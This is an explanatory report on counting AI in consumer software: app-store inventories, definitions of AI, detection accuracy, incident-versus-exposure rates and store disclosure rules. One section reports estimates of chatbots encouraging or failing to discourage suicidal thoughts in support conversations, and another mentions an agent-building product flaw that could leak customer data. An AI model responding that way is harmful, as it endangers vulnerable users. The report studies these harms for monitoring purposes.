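# Counting AI in consumer software: what app-store and software inventories reveal about where AI is used

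## What does an inventory of AI in consumer software count?

An AI inventory is a list of software products or systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Some inventories rely on declarations, in which a developer or organisation states in a store listing, form, policy or public register that its product uses AI. Others rely on detection, in which an outside observer examines the software or watches it run. A census is an inventory that aims to cover every member of a defined population, such as every app in one country's store.

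The software discussed here is mostly phone apps. Two careful inventories of the same app store can have very different totals because their makers looked for AI in different places, counted different things or defined "AI" differently.

### How an app reaches a phone

App developers usually combine their own code with software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies for jobs such as payments, advertising or image recognition. The developer uploads the result to a store, which delivers an app package to the phone (an APK on Google's Android, an IPA on Apple's iOS). On Android, the package can differ between phones. According to Google's *Reduce the size of your ML Kit Android app's APKs*, the store builds a version to suit each device and can deliver optional features later.

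An Android package holds compiled code, libraries, images and other assets, and a manifest file. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, built a tool that unpacks these parts and looks for AI in them. iPhone packages are harder to read because Apple encrypts the program inside, and the phone decrypts it only on loading. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, point out that reading the code therefore requires a "jailbroken" phone, one free of Apple's usual restrictions. Neither kind of package contains the software on the developer's own servers, where a good deal of AI runs.

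### Four places where the AI can run

A hypothetical photo app, Lumenbook, writes a one-line caption for each picture. Its developer can build this feature in four ways, and the user may not notice any difference.

The first is to put an on-device model inside the app package. The model is a file of numbers set by training, which the phone uses to turn a picture into a caption. The picture never leaves the phone. Li, Dang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, say that this design gives quick answers, protects privacy and needs no network, but that its main drawback is that a phone has far less computing power than a server. Anyone who opens the package can find the model file, unless the developer has encrypted or disguised it. Some model files are never in the package. For certain ready-made models, Google offers an "unbundled" option, in which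 Google Play services, a background component of Android, downloads the model separately and keeps it up to date.

Lumenbook could instead use a system-provided model, which belongs to the operating system and serves many apps. Google's developer guide *Gemini Nano* covers one such model, which can describe images, among other functions. An Android service called AICore distributes, updates and runs the model. Lumenbook's package would then contain code that calls the service, but no model file. On iPhones, according to Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning*, developers have the same kind of access to the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

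With cloud AI, the model runs on a remote server. Lumenbook might send each picture directly to an AI provider such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and get a caption back. The provider's web address then appears in the app's network traffic and usually in its code, so an observer can often tell that the app uses AI and whose AI it is.

In the fourth design, Lumenbook sends the picture to a relay server that its developer runs, which passes it on to the provider. To an observer, the request looks much like any other upload to the developer's site. The developer can switch providers or remove the AI altogether without changing the package. Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) surveyed popular Android apps in *Smart at what cost?* and acknowledged that their method missed developers who reach remote models this way.

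Relays are common, at least among apps that advertise AI. Gao and colleagues searched Apple's US store for AI terms, picked out free apps with working language-model features, and recorded what the apps sent. They identified 60 apps that sent a key directly to a known AI provider and 355 that went through the developer's own server. They recognised relays by traces of the model in their replies, such as its name or a count of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Relays are much harder to detect when developers remove those traces.

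The four places are also getting harder to tell apart in code. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that a single programming interface would give developers access to its on-device model, its larger model on Apple's servers, and outside models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers can swap models while the app is running. An observer who finds that interface in Lumenbook's code has good reason to suspect AI but cannot tell from the interface alone where the AI runs.

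### Units of counting

Suppose Lumenbook's developer chooses the system-provided model and uses it both to write captions and to power a search box that finds pictures by their content. The figures below are invented.

| Unit | One item is | Lumenbook's score |
|---|---|---|
| App | a store entry with any AI in it | 1 |
| Component | an AI-related piece of code, model file or web address in the package | 40 |
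| Model | an AI model file in the package | 0 |
| Deployment | one model doing one job in one product | 2 |
| User | a person who uses the AI features in a given month | 30,000 |
| Request | one call to the model in that month | 600,000 |

All six scores are correct. Even within a single row, a score can depend on how a term is defined. If "model" means a model that the app uses rather than a file included in the app, Lumenbook's score changes from 0 to 1.

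Published studies show the same spread. Liu and colleagues count an app as an AI app if it has at least one AI component. They found 1,366 such apps in one set, containing 11,081 AI components, or about eight per app. Of these components, 10,285 were code packages and programming interfaces, 644 were model files, and 120 were web requests. A component total therefore depends heavily on how finely programmers divide their code. If the makers of a popular SDK split it into more parts, the total rises even though phones run no more AI than before.

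Almeida and colleagues examined 16,653 apps and found 1,666 model files in 342 of them. Comparing the files' digital fingerprints showed only 318 distinct models, since many developers had shipped the same off-the-shelf ones. Someone tracing a fault in a widely copied face detector needs to know about distinct models and the apps that carry them, and the total number of files is of little help. In the same set, 524 apps called cloud AI services from Google or Amazon, so the number of "AI apps" also depended on whether the researchers looked for model files or cloud calls.

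Totals of apps, components or models do not measure exposure, meaning how many people, conversations or decisions an AI system reaches. A count of model files gives a model that rarely runs the same weight as one that runs often. Almeida and colleagues did not record how often apps ran their models, but they expected some, such as credit-card scanners, to run rarely and others, such as detectors of physical activity, to run often.

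### Where the definition of AI draws the line

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, classes a machine-based system as AI if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same wording. But the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness (the capacity to change after release) in the definition itself, while the OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in both. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some degree of autonomy as necessary and adaptiveness as optional, so a model that does not change after release can still be AI. The guidelines are not binding,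 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "infers". The European Commission interprets it to cover systems that learn from data and systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules written by people, such as a database query or a forecast that just repeats last week's average. The line between encoded expertise and a long list of fixed rules is not sharp, and three everyday functions show how this affects a count.

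One of the European Commission's examples of AI is a spam filter that learned from emails people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". By the same reasoning, a filter that blocks a fixed list of senders would not count as AI, even though both filters move messages to the same junk folder.

Recommendation feeds can similarly be AI or not, and the European Commission accepts that both kinds of system can produce recommendations. A feed that shows the newest posts first follows a rule somebody wrote, while one that learns from each viewer's past behaviour is AI. Telling them apart may require knowing how the company built its ranking system, which is usually on the company's servers.

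The barcode reader is the hardest of the three to classify. Barcodes follow a published scheme, so a program can read them without AI by measuring the bars and looking up the digits by fixed rules. But the reader in Google's *Scan barcodes with ML Kit on Android* uses a machine-learning model, which the developer can bundle with the app or leave for later download. Almeida and colleagues listed barcode recognition among the main uses of cloud AI in their apps. Apple presents barcode readers as tools that a language model can call, so a component that may not be AI can be part of a feature that clearly is. The European Commission does not mention barcode readers and holds that no exhaustive list of what does and doesn't count as AI is possible. The most natural interpretation is that a barcode reader counts if it learned from examples, but whoever compiles an inventory has to decide this and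 publish the decision.

What an inventory looks for can change its total considerably. A phone might have three apps: a mail app with a trained spam filter that runs on the provider's servers, a video app with a learned feed that also runs on servers, and a shopping app with a barcode-reading model included in its package. An inventory of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, would count none of these apps. An inventory of trained models, wherever they run, would count all three. A search for model files in the app packages would find only the one in the shopping app.

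Researchers' definitions of AI vary too. Almeida and colleagues looked for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent AI. Li and colleagues also included older techniques, such as decision trees and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The European Commission places some uses of logistic regression outside the Act's definition of AI. It also expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so the legal definition does not identify which software the law regulates.

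### Declared use and actual use

Declared use is AI that a developer or organisation states it uses. Actual use is AI that really runs when people use the product. Setting one against the other gives four possibilities:

| | AI actually runs | No AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| **AI declared** | correct declaration | claimed but absent |
| **AI not declared** | present but undeclared | correct silence |

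Two of the cells are errors. Lumenbook would be "claimed but absent" if its listing promised AI captions but the app only filled in the date and place from a template. It would be "present but undeclared" if a model wrote the captions and the developer never mentioned it. Either error can be unintentional. For example, a developer who thinks "AI" means chatbots may not declare a trained spam filter.

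Gao and colleagues' testers were able to try 666 of the apps that the AI search terms had turned up, and they saw no working language-model feature in 222 of them, or a third. Some of these 222 apps may falsely claim to use AI, but the evidence for that is limited. The testers spent at most five minutes on each app, and an app can match a search term without claiming to use AI. For example, one of the terms was "Gemini", which is also a sign of the zodiac.

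Outsiders rarely observe actual use directly. They rely instead on detected use, which is the AI that an observer finds by examining the software or its behaviour. Detection can miss AI that runs all day because a relay server hides it. It can also count an app whose package contains AI code that the app never calls, or only a word that suggests AI. Liu and colleagues checked nine apps that the detection tool of Li and colleagues had flagged but their own tool had not. Seven had been flagged because of terms such as "DecisionTreeClassifier" in data files, which Liu and colleagues did not accept as convincing evidence of AI.

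### Measuring the quality of a count

Four measures describe how well a method of counting performs. Suppose that a store has 1,000 apps, that 200 of them use AI, and that a detection method gives these results:

| | Uses AI | Does not use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| **Not flagged** | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all the apps that use AI: 200 / 1,000, or 20%.
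- Precision is the share of flagged apps that really use AI: 140 / 180, or about 78%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real AI apps that the method flags: 140 / 200, or 70%.
- Specificity is the share of non-AI apps that the method correctly leaves alone: 760 / 800, or 95%.

The method counts 180 AI apps where there are 200, a modest undercount. With the same recall and specificity, in a store where only 20 of 1,000 apps use AI, it would find 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Precision would drop to 22%, and the total would be 63 AI apps, more than three times the true number. A precision figure from one population of apps therefore can't be assumed to hold for another where AI is rarer or more common.

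Recall is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires knowing what AI the method missed. To test their tool, Liu and colleagues had two of the paper's authors label 49,371 components from 382 apps by hand, and reported a precision of 98.05% and a recall of 93.31%. Both percentages are for components, not apps, and cover only components the tool had already extracted from the app packages. AI behind a relay server may leave no such component, in which case it is not counted as a miss in the recall figure.

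## Why do regulators and researchers want these counts?

Regulators and researchers want these counts mainly because they cannot interpret the number of AI incidents without knowing how much people use AI. Public databases of incidents are growing quickly. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from these two databases and a third collection. The yearly number of these incidents rose sharply from about 2020 and faster still after 2022.

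That rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous to children, that more children use AI, or that journalists write about it more. Jiao and colleagues accept that their figures describe what reaches the public record and do not measure how often children who use AI come to harm.

### Three causes of a rising count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use the system (its exposure), and how often each use does harm. Put as a formula:

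reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose Lumenbook, the hypothetical photo app, sometimes writes insulting captions. Users report 100 of them one year and 200 the next. Over the same period, the app's output triples from 10 million captions to 30 million, so reports per million captions fall by a third, from 10 to about 6.7. Lumenbook produces more insulting captions in total, but each caption is less likely to be insulting. Reports would also have doubled if output had stayed at 10 million and each caption had become twice as likely to be insulting, so someone with only the incident figures could not distinguish the two cases.

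This calculation assumes that users report the same share of insults in both years. If they reported 20% in the first year but only 10% in the second because they were tired of complaining, the true number of insulting captions rose from 500 to 2,000, and the true rate rose by a third, from 50 per million to about 67. Exposure data remove one unknown from the formula, but the reporting share still needs separate evidence.

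Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with good records of both harm and use. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws on news coverage, for 2019 to early 2025 in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The monthly figures from the two sources had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant match either. News coverage was a poor guide to the number of collisions, even though journalists follow the industry closely.

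In the same study, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles tended to fall. That decline was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

National figures show a larger change. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crash reports to the US road-safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold increase. They estimate that mileage grew 3.3-fold, from about 57 million to 187 million, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because, for 2025, they had to extrapolate from an industry estimate and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the regulator's crash data include no exposure figures. They also warn that a rate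 can mislead when systems operate in different conditions, since a crash is more likely in a mile of crowded city driving than in a mile on a quiet road.

### A framework for comparing harm with use

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for AI products that have no equivalent of a mileage record, which is most of them. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT). For Lumenbook, the question might be "Among captions for photos of people, how many per year insult the person shown?" To write it, the analyst has to define harm and exposure before looking for data.

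The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. The framework sorts the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as surveys and published user numbers.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate at all. The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

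Confidence in the final result is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate. The analyst then compares the two trends, which gives one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs targeted protection |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: continue the current strategy |

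Mengesha and colleagues answer "Unclassifiable" when they cannot determine a trend from the evidence. They gave that answer for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake scams. Attackers do not disclose their tools, and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

### The case of chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The goal is to count how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, had a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Such a response counts as a harm whether or not an injury followed.

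No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated their number by combining partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to their estimate of US users of all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

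To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's published tests of how its models respond in such conversations. They put the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates gave estimates of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew about 1.7-fold while exposure grew 3-fold. The share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. The trajectory is "Mitigating", with medium confidence. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 58.6% of the results were Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

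The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on one company's figures. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots in general became safer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' products may differ, especially the companion chatbots popular with teenagers, and that ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. "Mitigating" is also compatible with growing harm, since the researchers estimate that there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

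Incident databases would have been little help. The researchers found only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in their OECD results after removing duplicates and general articles. Most of the matching news reports were about physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, and a bad response that leads to neither rarely makes the news.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that, for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. Researchers rarely know how many people use a given system, how many decisions it makes or how many conversations it holds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a system in which developers and users report harms after release, partly to narrow the gap between what industry and government know. This would improve the count of harms, but researchers would still not know how much the AI systems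 are used.

An inventory can supply some of the missing information. The chatbot study estimated user numbers partly from web traffic to the main AI platforms, so it could easily have missed a companion chatbot that people reach only through a phone app. With a list of apps that contain chatbots, researchers could find such omissions and know which apps' user numbers to ask for.

### Other uses of an inventory

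Regulators cannot inspect every product, so they need a way to choose which ones to inspect. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously analyse deployed AI systems for potential harms. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data that governments could request from companies for this purpose, including the number of users, the volume of requests from each sector, and what people use the AI for, such as therapy or screening job applications. A regulator with these data could start with the most common sensitive uses. The EU's Digital Services Act set a precedent for sorting by size by singling out platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU.

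An inventory also helps when a shared component proves faulty. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for the general-purpose models that other companies build on. A flaw in one of these models could quickly reach every application that depends on it. Flaws in widely used tools can spread in the same way. Researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, that affected every agent built with it and could leak customer data.

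To find everyone affected, an investigator has to search the inventory in reverse, from the component to the products that contain it. A list that records only whether each product uses AI doesn't allow this. The model's developer may not know which products contain it either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research showing that developers do not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. Participants in the institute's workshops also complained that there are no web standards for discovering which sites use AI, or which models they use.

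A third use is to check whether a rule changed anything. If researchers count with the same method before and after the rule, errors that stay constant largely cancel out. But if the method improves in between, from finding 50% of AI apps to finding 70%, the count will rise by 40% even if no developer has added any AI. An inventory can also show which products are missing from a register that should include them.

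Abraham and colleagues compared deepfake risk before and after policy changes. They found that their measure of risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but found no such benefit from later, broader policies such as the EU's AI Act. The evidence for the TikTok effect is thin. Their database contained very few deepfake incidents before 2023, and they had to estimate exposure from the popularity of eight projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is a distant proxy for how many deepfakes people make or see.

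Insurers need the same information to set prices. According to Trout and colleagues, the basic formula for expected loss is severity × probability × usage. Insurers usually estimate usage from a company's size or revenue, which cannot distinguish a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI from one that runs many automated customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer direct measures, such as the number of requests a company sends to a model. An insurer also has to know how many of its customers rely on the same model, because one fault could lead them all to claim at once.

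Trout and colleagues also tried to measure incidents against usage for advanced AI as a whole. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80%. The ratio fell in nearly every version of the calculation, but the size of the fall means little because there are only three yearly data points and the "incidents" include lawsuits and banned accounts as well as actual harms.

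### Does a count of products say anything about risk?

The total number of AI apps is by itself a poor measure of risk, because it counts an app with a billion users the same as an app with ten. Suppose a store has 1,000 AI apps, one with a billion users and the other 999 with ten each. An inventory that missed only the largest app would find 99.9% of the apps but only about 0.001% of the users.

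The remedy is to weight each product by both how much people use it and what it does. If Lumenbook captions 600,000 holiday photos in a month and a recruitment app screens 6,000 job applications, Lumenbook has 100 times the usage, but an unfair rejection does far more damage than a clumsy caption. Trout and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing pricing, that an AI agent in financial services is a greater risk than the same agent managing a shop's stock. There is no agreed formula for weighing captions against job applications, so it is safer to publish usage separately for each function than to combine everything into one risk score.

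What an app does also determines which kind of usage matters. For the risk Mengesha and colleagues studied, the relevant figure was the small share of conversations that touched on suicide or self-harm. A companion app with a modest number of vulnerable users could have more of these conversations than its total usage would suggest.

An app can put people at risk even if they don't use it. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to turn ordinary photos of their classmates into fake nude images. The girls in the photos had never used the app. An app like this could deserve high priority from regulators even if it had very few users.

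Weighting therefore makes a complete list more important, since nobody can weight a product they have not found. The weights are harder to obtain. Lin and colleagues note that the companies that operate AI systems usually have the most complete usage records, but may also have an interest in how an evaluation turns out. Stein and colleagues add that companies may consider detailed usage figures commercially sensitive and that users expect their conversations to stay private. Stein and colleagues suggest that a survey may be enough for the simplest weight, the number of users.

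## What do store listings and developers' declarations say about AI?

The simplest way to count AI apps is to search store listings for words such as "AI", because anyone can read a listing without installing the app. *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the app maker Obelisk Club, applies this method to 178,637 apps that appeared in the top charts of Apple's App Store in 173 countries and regions between October 9 and November 6, 2026. Of these, 17,456 (9.8%) mentioned AI.

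### Counting AI words in listings

The share varies widely between categories. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Category | Apps in the charts | Share mentioning AI | Apps mentioning AI (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics & Design | 2,644 | 43.0% | 1,140 |
| Photo & Video | 5,073 | 23.4% | 1,190 |
| Productivity | 7,671 | 16.9% | 1,300 |
| Education | 15,799 | 12.9% | 2,040 |
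| Finance | 11,266 | 7.7% | 870 |
| Games | 7,325 | 4.5% | 330 |
| Shopping | 7,234 | 3.2% | 230 |
| Navigation | 5,400 | 2.6% | 140 |

Among app categories, Graphics & Design has the highest share of apps that mention AI, and Navigation has the lowest. But Education has the largest number of these apps, so a regulator who looked only at percentages could overlook it.

Obelisk Club counted an app if its name or the start of its description mentioned AI, GPT, machine learning, "generative" or "chatbot". This method would miss an app that advertises "smart captions" and mentions AI only in the last paragraph of its description. It could also miss a French or Spanish listing that uses the abbreviation "IA", and it could count a drawing app that promises "no AI".

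The charts also leave out apps that were not popular enough to chart, so 9.8% is not the share for the whole store. Among the charting apps, 20.3% had gone a year or more without an update, including 9.8% that had gone more than three years. These apps are less likely to have new AI features, so the share among actively maintained apps is probably somewhat higher.

Briskman (2025), writing for the market-research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *AI is Everywhere* that apps mentioning terms such as "AI", "machine learning" or "LLM" (large language model) had 7.5 billion downloads in the first half of 2025, about 10% of all app downloads worldwide. This percentage is similar to Obelisk Club's, but it gives popular apps more weight. That makes it a closer measure of people's exposure to AI, although many people download an app and never use its AI features.

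Sensor Tower's total was 52% higher than a year earlier, but demand for AI apps may have grown by less, because the total also rises when existing apps add "AI" to their descriptions. If an app with 50 million downloads every six months does this, the total rises by 50 million even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. Briskman also found that "AI" appears more than 100,000 times in descriptions on Apple's and Google's stores, but the number of apps using the term could be much lower because one description can repeat it many times.

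### Why a keyword count can be too high or too low

Developers have a commercial reason to mention AI. In Sensor Tower's sample, median downloads rose by 2.9% in the month a developer added an AI term to an app's name or description, and Briskman reports median growth of 4.1% for the following two months. The added term may not have caused this growth. Briskman acknowledges that many of these apps probably gained new AI features at the same time, and the analysis does not compare them with similar apps whose listings stayed the same.

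Income may matter more to developers than downloads. Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) reports that economists at the consultancy Analysis Group found four times more growth in billings in 2025 for apps with consumer-facing AI. In Obelisk Club's figures, 19.9% of free apps that sell purchases or subscriptions mention AI, compared with 6.6% of those that don't. One possible reason is that developers who pay an AI provider for every request need income from users. But Obelisk Club searched descriptions to identify both AI and paid features, so apps with long sales pitches are more likely to be counted as having both.

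In Apple's US store, Productivity and Utilities listings often used "AI" to describe a specific feature, but Entertainment and Lifestyle listings frequently used it vaguely to seem credible, according to an analysis summarised in Game Industry Library's *ai is the most used keyword in 6 app store categories*. The analysts warn that generic claims can put off people who are searching for something specific. Gao and colleagues also found that some apps that turn up in searches for AI show no working AI feature when testers run them.

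Counts based on store listings, however, can miss routine uses of AI. A navigation app may predict traffic with a trained model, and a shopping app may use one to decide which products to show first, but neither developer needs the word "AI" to attract users. The low percentages for Navigation and Shopping are therefore better evidence of how developers market these apps than of how many of the apps use AI.

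The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. In a hypothetical store of 1,000 apps, 98 listings mention AI, but 20 of those apps have no AI and another 150 apps use AI without mentioning it. The true total is 228, so the keyword search has a precision of about 80% but a recall of 34%. Nobody can calculate these figures for the real store from listings alone, so 9.8% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for actual use.

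### China's question to developers

Since September 1, 2025, app stores in China have had to ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI services, so developers can no longer choose whether to mention it. Article 7 of the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires stores to ask this when they review an app for release. If the app does provide these services, the store must also check the developer's materials on labelling.

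These labels are either explicit or implicit. Explicit labels are notices that users can see or hear, such as a line of text beside a picture. Implicit labels are entries in a file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it) that include the service provider's name or code and a reference number. An implicit label could help someone compiling an inventory connect a picture found elsewhere to the service that generated it.

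Unlike a keyword search, Article 7 covers developers who would never advertise AI, because stores must put the question to every developer whose app they review. The answers could therefore be close to a census of declared generative AI in each store.

But the census would have gaps. The Measures define synthetic content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information that AI generates or synthesises, so a trained spam filter would not count, though Lumenbook's captions probably would. Stores also ask the question at the review stage, and a developer can later add AI on a remote server without changing the app package. Article 7 does not require stores to publish the answers or combine them into one list.

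The biggest weakness is that Article 7 requires stores to check only the developers who answer yes, so a developer can avoid the paperwork by answering no. The Measures have no equivalent for apps of the step they require for content that people post online. If a platform detects traces of AI in that content, it must mark it as suspected AI, even if the user declares nothing and the file has no implicit label.

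Article 12 requires providers to submit labelling materials when they file their algorithms with regulators. This filing is separate from store review, so it gives the authorities a second way to learn of these services.

### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Apple's main disclosure rule on AI is about personal data. Under the February 2026 edition of the *App Review Guidelines*, Apple's rules for getting an app into its store, developers must clearly disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. The rule dates from Apple's revision of the guidelines on November 13, 2025, according to PPC Land's *apple tightens app store age controls and data sharing disclosure*.

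Apple does reject apps under this rule. *iOS App Review* and *My App Review Rejection*, two posts on Apple's developer forum, quote almost identical rejection notices. In each, Apple's reviewers wrote that the app "appears to share" personal data with another company's AI. They wanted the developer to state what data the app would send, name the recipient and ask for permission. Both developers had already tried to fix the problem at least once. Two posts can't show how often Apple finds a developer who hasn't disclosed such sharing. The word "appears" suggests that reviewers may have to infer the sharing from what they see.

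In its *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, the software-testing firm QAwerk interprets the rule broadly, applying it to a support chatbot, a document summariser and a recommendation system trained by an outside firm. The test is whether personal data leaves the device and reaches a model that the developer's company does not own. An AI feature that keeps all data on the phone would not meet this test, nor would one that runs the developer's own model on the developer's own server.

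Where the rule applies, developers make the disclosure to users, but the guidelines do not require a standard "uses AI" entry in the store listing. To collect these disclosures, a researcher would have to open each app or read its privacy policy, which every developer must link to.

Several other rules in the guidelines create records of AI, although Apple did not write them for that purpose:

- Developers must describe every new feature specifically in notes to Apple's reviewers. Apple therefore receives descriptions of AI features that outsiders never see.
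- Developers must list significant changes in the public "What's New" text, so an archive of these texts could help to date the arrival of an AI feature.
- An app that offers chatbots from outside its own package must provide an index of them, with a link to each. For apps that host many chatbots, this index is a small inventory in itself.
- Apple can remove an app whose developer promotes services that it does not offer. This would cover a false claim to use AI.

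The first of these rules also bans hidden features. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that Apple tightened its guidelines again in October 2026 to deal with "bait-and-switch" apps.

### What Google's Data Safety form covers

Developers on Google Play, the main Android store, must complete a form called the Data Safety section, and Google displays the answers in the app's listing. As Ferrari, Habbati and colleagues (2026) describe in *PolicyGapper*, developers select the data the app collects or shares from 38 types in 14 categories, such as location or photos and videos. They also select purposes from a list of seven, including analytics, advertising and "app functionality". None of the categories or purposes identifies AI, so a developer who sends photos to a language model could truthfully select only "app functionality" as the purpose.

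Google's definitions also exclude a good deal of AI. "Collection" means sending data off the device, so a developer does not have to declare data that a model processes on the phone. Data that a server holds in memory for an immediate task and discards without logging is also exempt. "Sharing" means passing data to a third party, but Google does not count a service provider that acts only on the developer's behalf and instructions. An AI provider could qualify as a service provider, depending on what it does with the data.

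The next table shows how all three sets of rules apply to Lumenbook's captions if the photos show identifiable people, the server keeps the photos, and the captions count as a generative AI service.

| Where the model runs | Apple: tell users about third-party AI? | Google: what goes on the form? | China: tell the store about generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | No | Nothing about the photos | Yes |
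| On an AI provider's server | Yes | Photos collected, possibly also shared | Yes |
| On an AI provider's server, through a relay server | Yes | Photos collected, possibly also shared | Yes |
| On the developer's own server | No | Photos collected | Yes |

A relay server does not change what the developer has to declare, because Apple's and Google's rules both cover data that the developer's server forwards to someone else. But it makes a false or missing declaration harder to notice. The result is the same in every row only for the Chinese rule, because Article 7 does not depend on where the model runs.

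### How accurate are store privacy labels?

Privacy labels (Google's Data Safety section and Apple's equivalent) show how well developers fill in forms, which is useful here because the same people would answer a question about AI, in the same stores and with similarly little checking. The comparison is imperfect, because whether an app generates text or images is an easier question than which of 38 types of data it collects and why. Developers' motives also differ, since they usually look better if they declare less data collection, but some gain from declaring more AI.

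*PolicyGapper* (2026), *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) and *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of the same apps.

| Study | Apps compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khatun and colleagues | 6,051 apps | Label and policy disagreed on 33.1% of entries about collection and 31.1% about sharing |
| Silva and colleagues | 3,400 games and 1,254 other apps | About 53% of games and 61% of other apps had a mismatch |
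| Ferrari and colleagues | 330 top-ranked apps | 2,689 data types appeared in the policy but not in the label, about eight per app |

The percentages look inconsistent partly because some count individual entries and others count apps. Khatun and colleagues made 28 comparisons for each app, checking 14 categories once for collection and once for sharing. With an error rate of about a third per entry, more than 90% of apps had at least one item missing from the label.

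The agreement on the other two-thirds of entries is also less impressive than it sounds, because most apps do not collect most kinds of data, so the label and the policy would often both be blank by chance. Khatun and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

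The 53% figure from Silva and colleagues should be treated with some caution. It implies that label and policy matched perfectly for 46.7% of the games. But they also report that labels included, on average, only 23.75% of the types of collected data they found in the policies. If the labels for 46.7% of the games included every type, the average across all the games would be at least 46.7%. So either the two figures cover different sets of games, or one of them is wrong.

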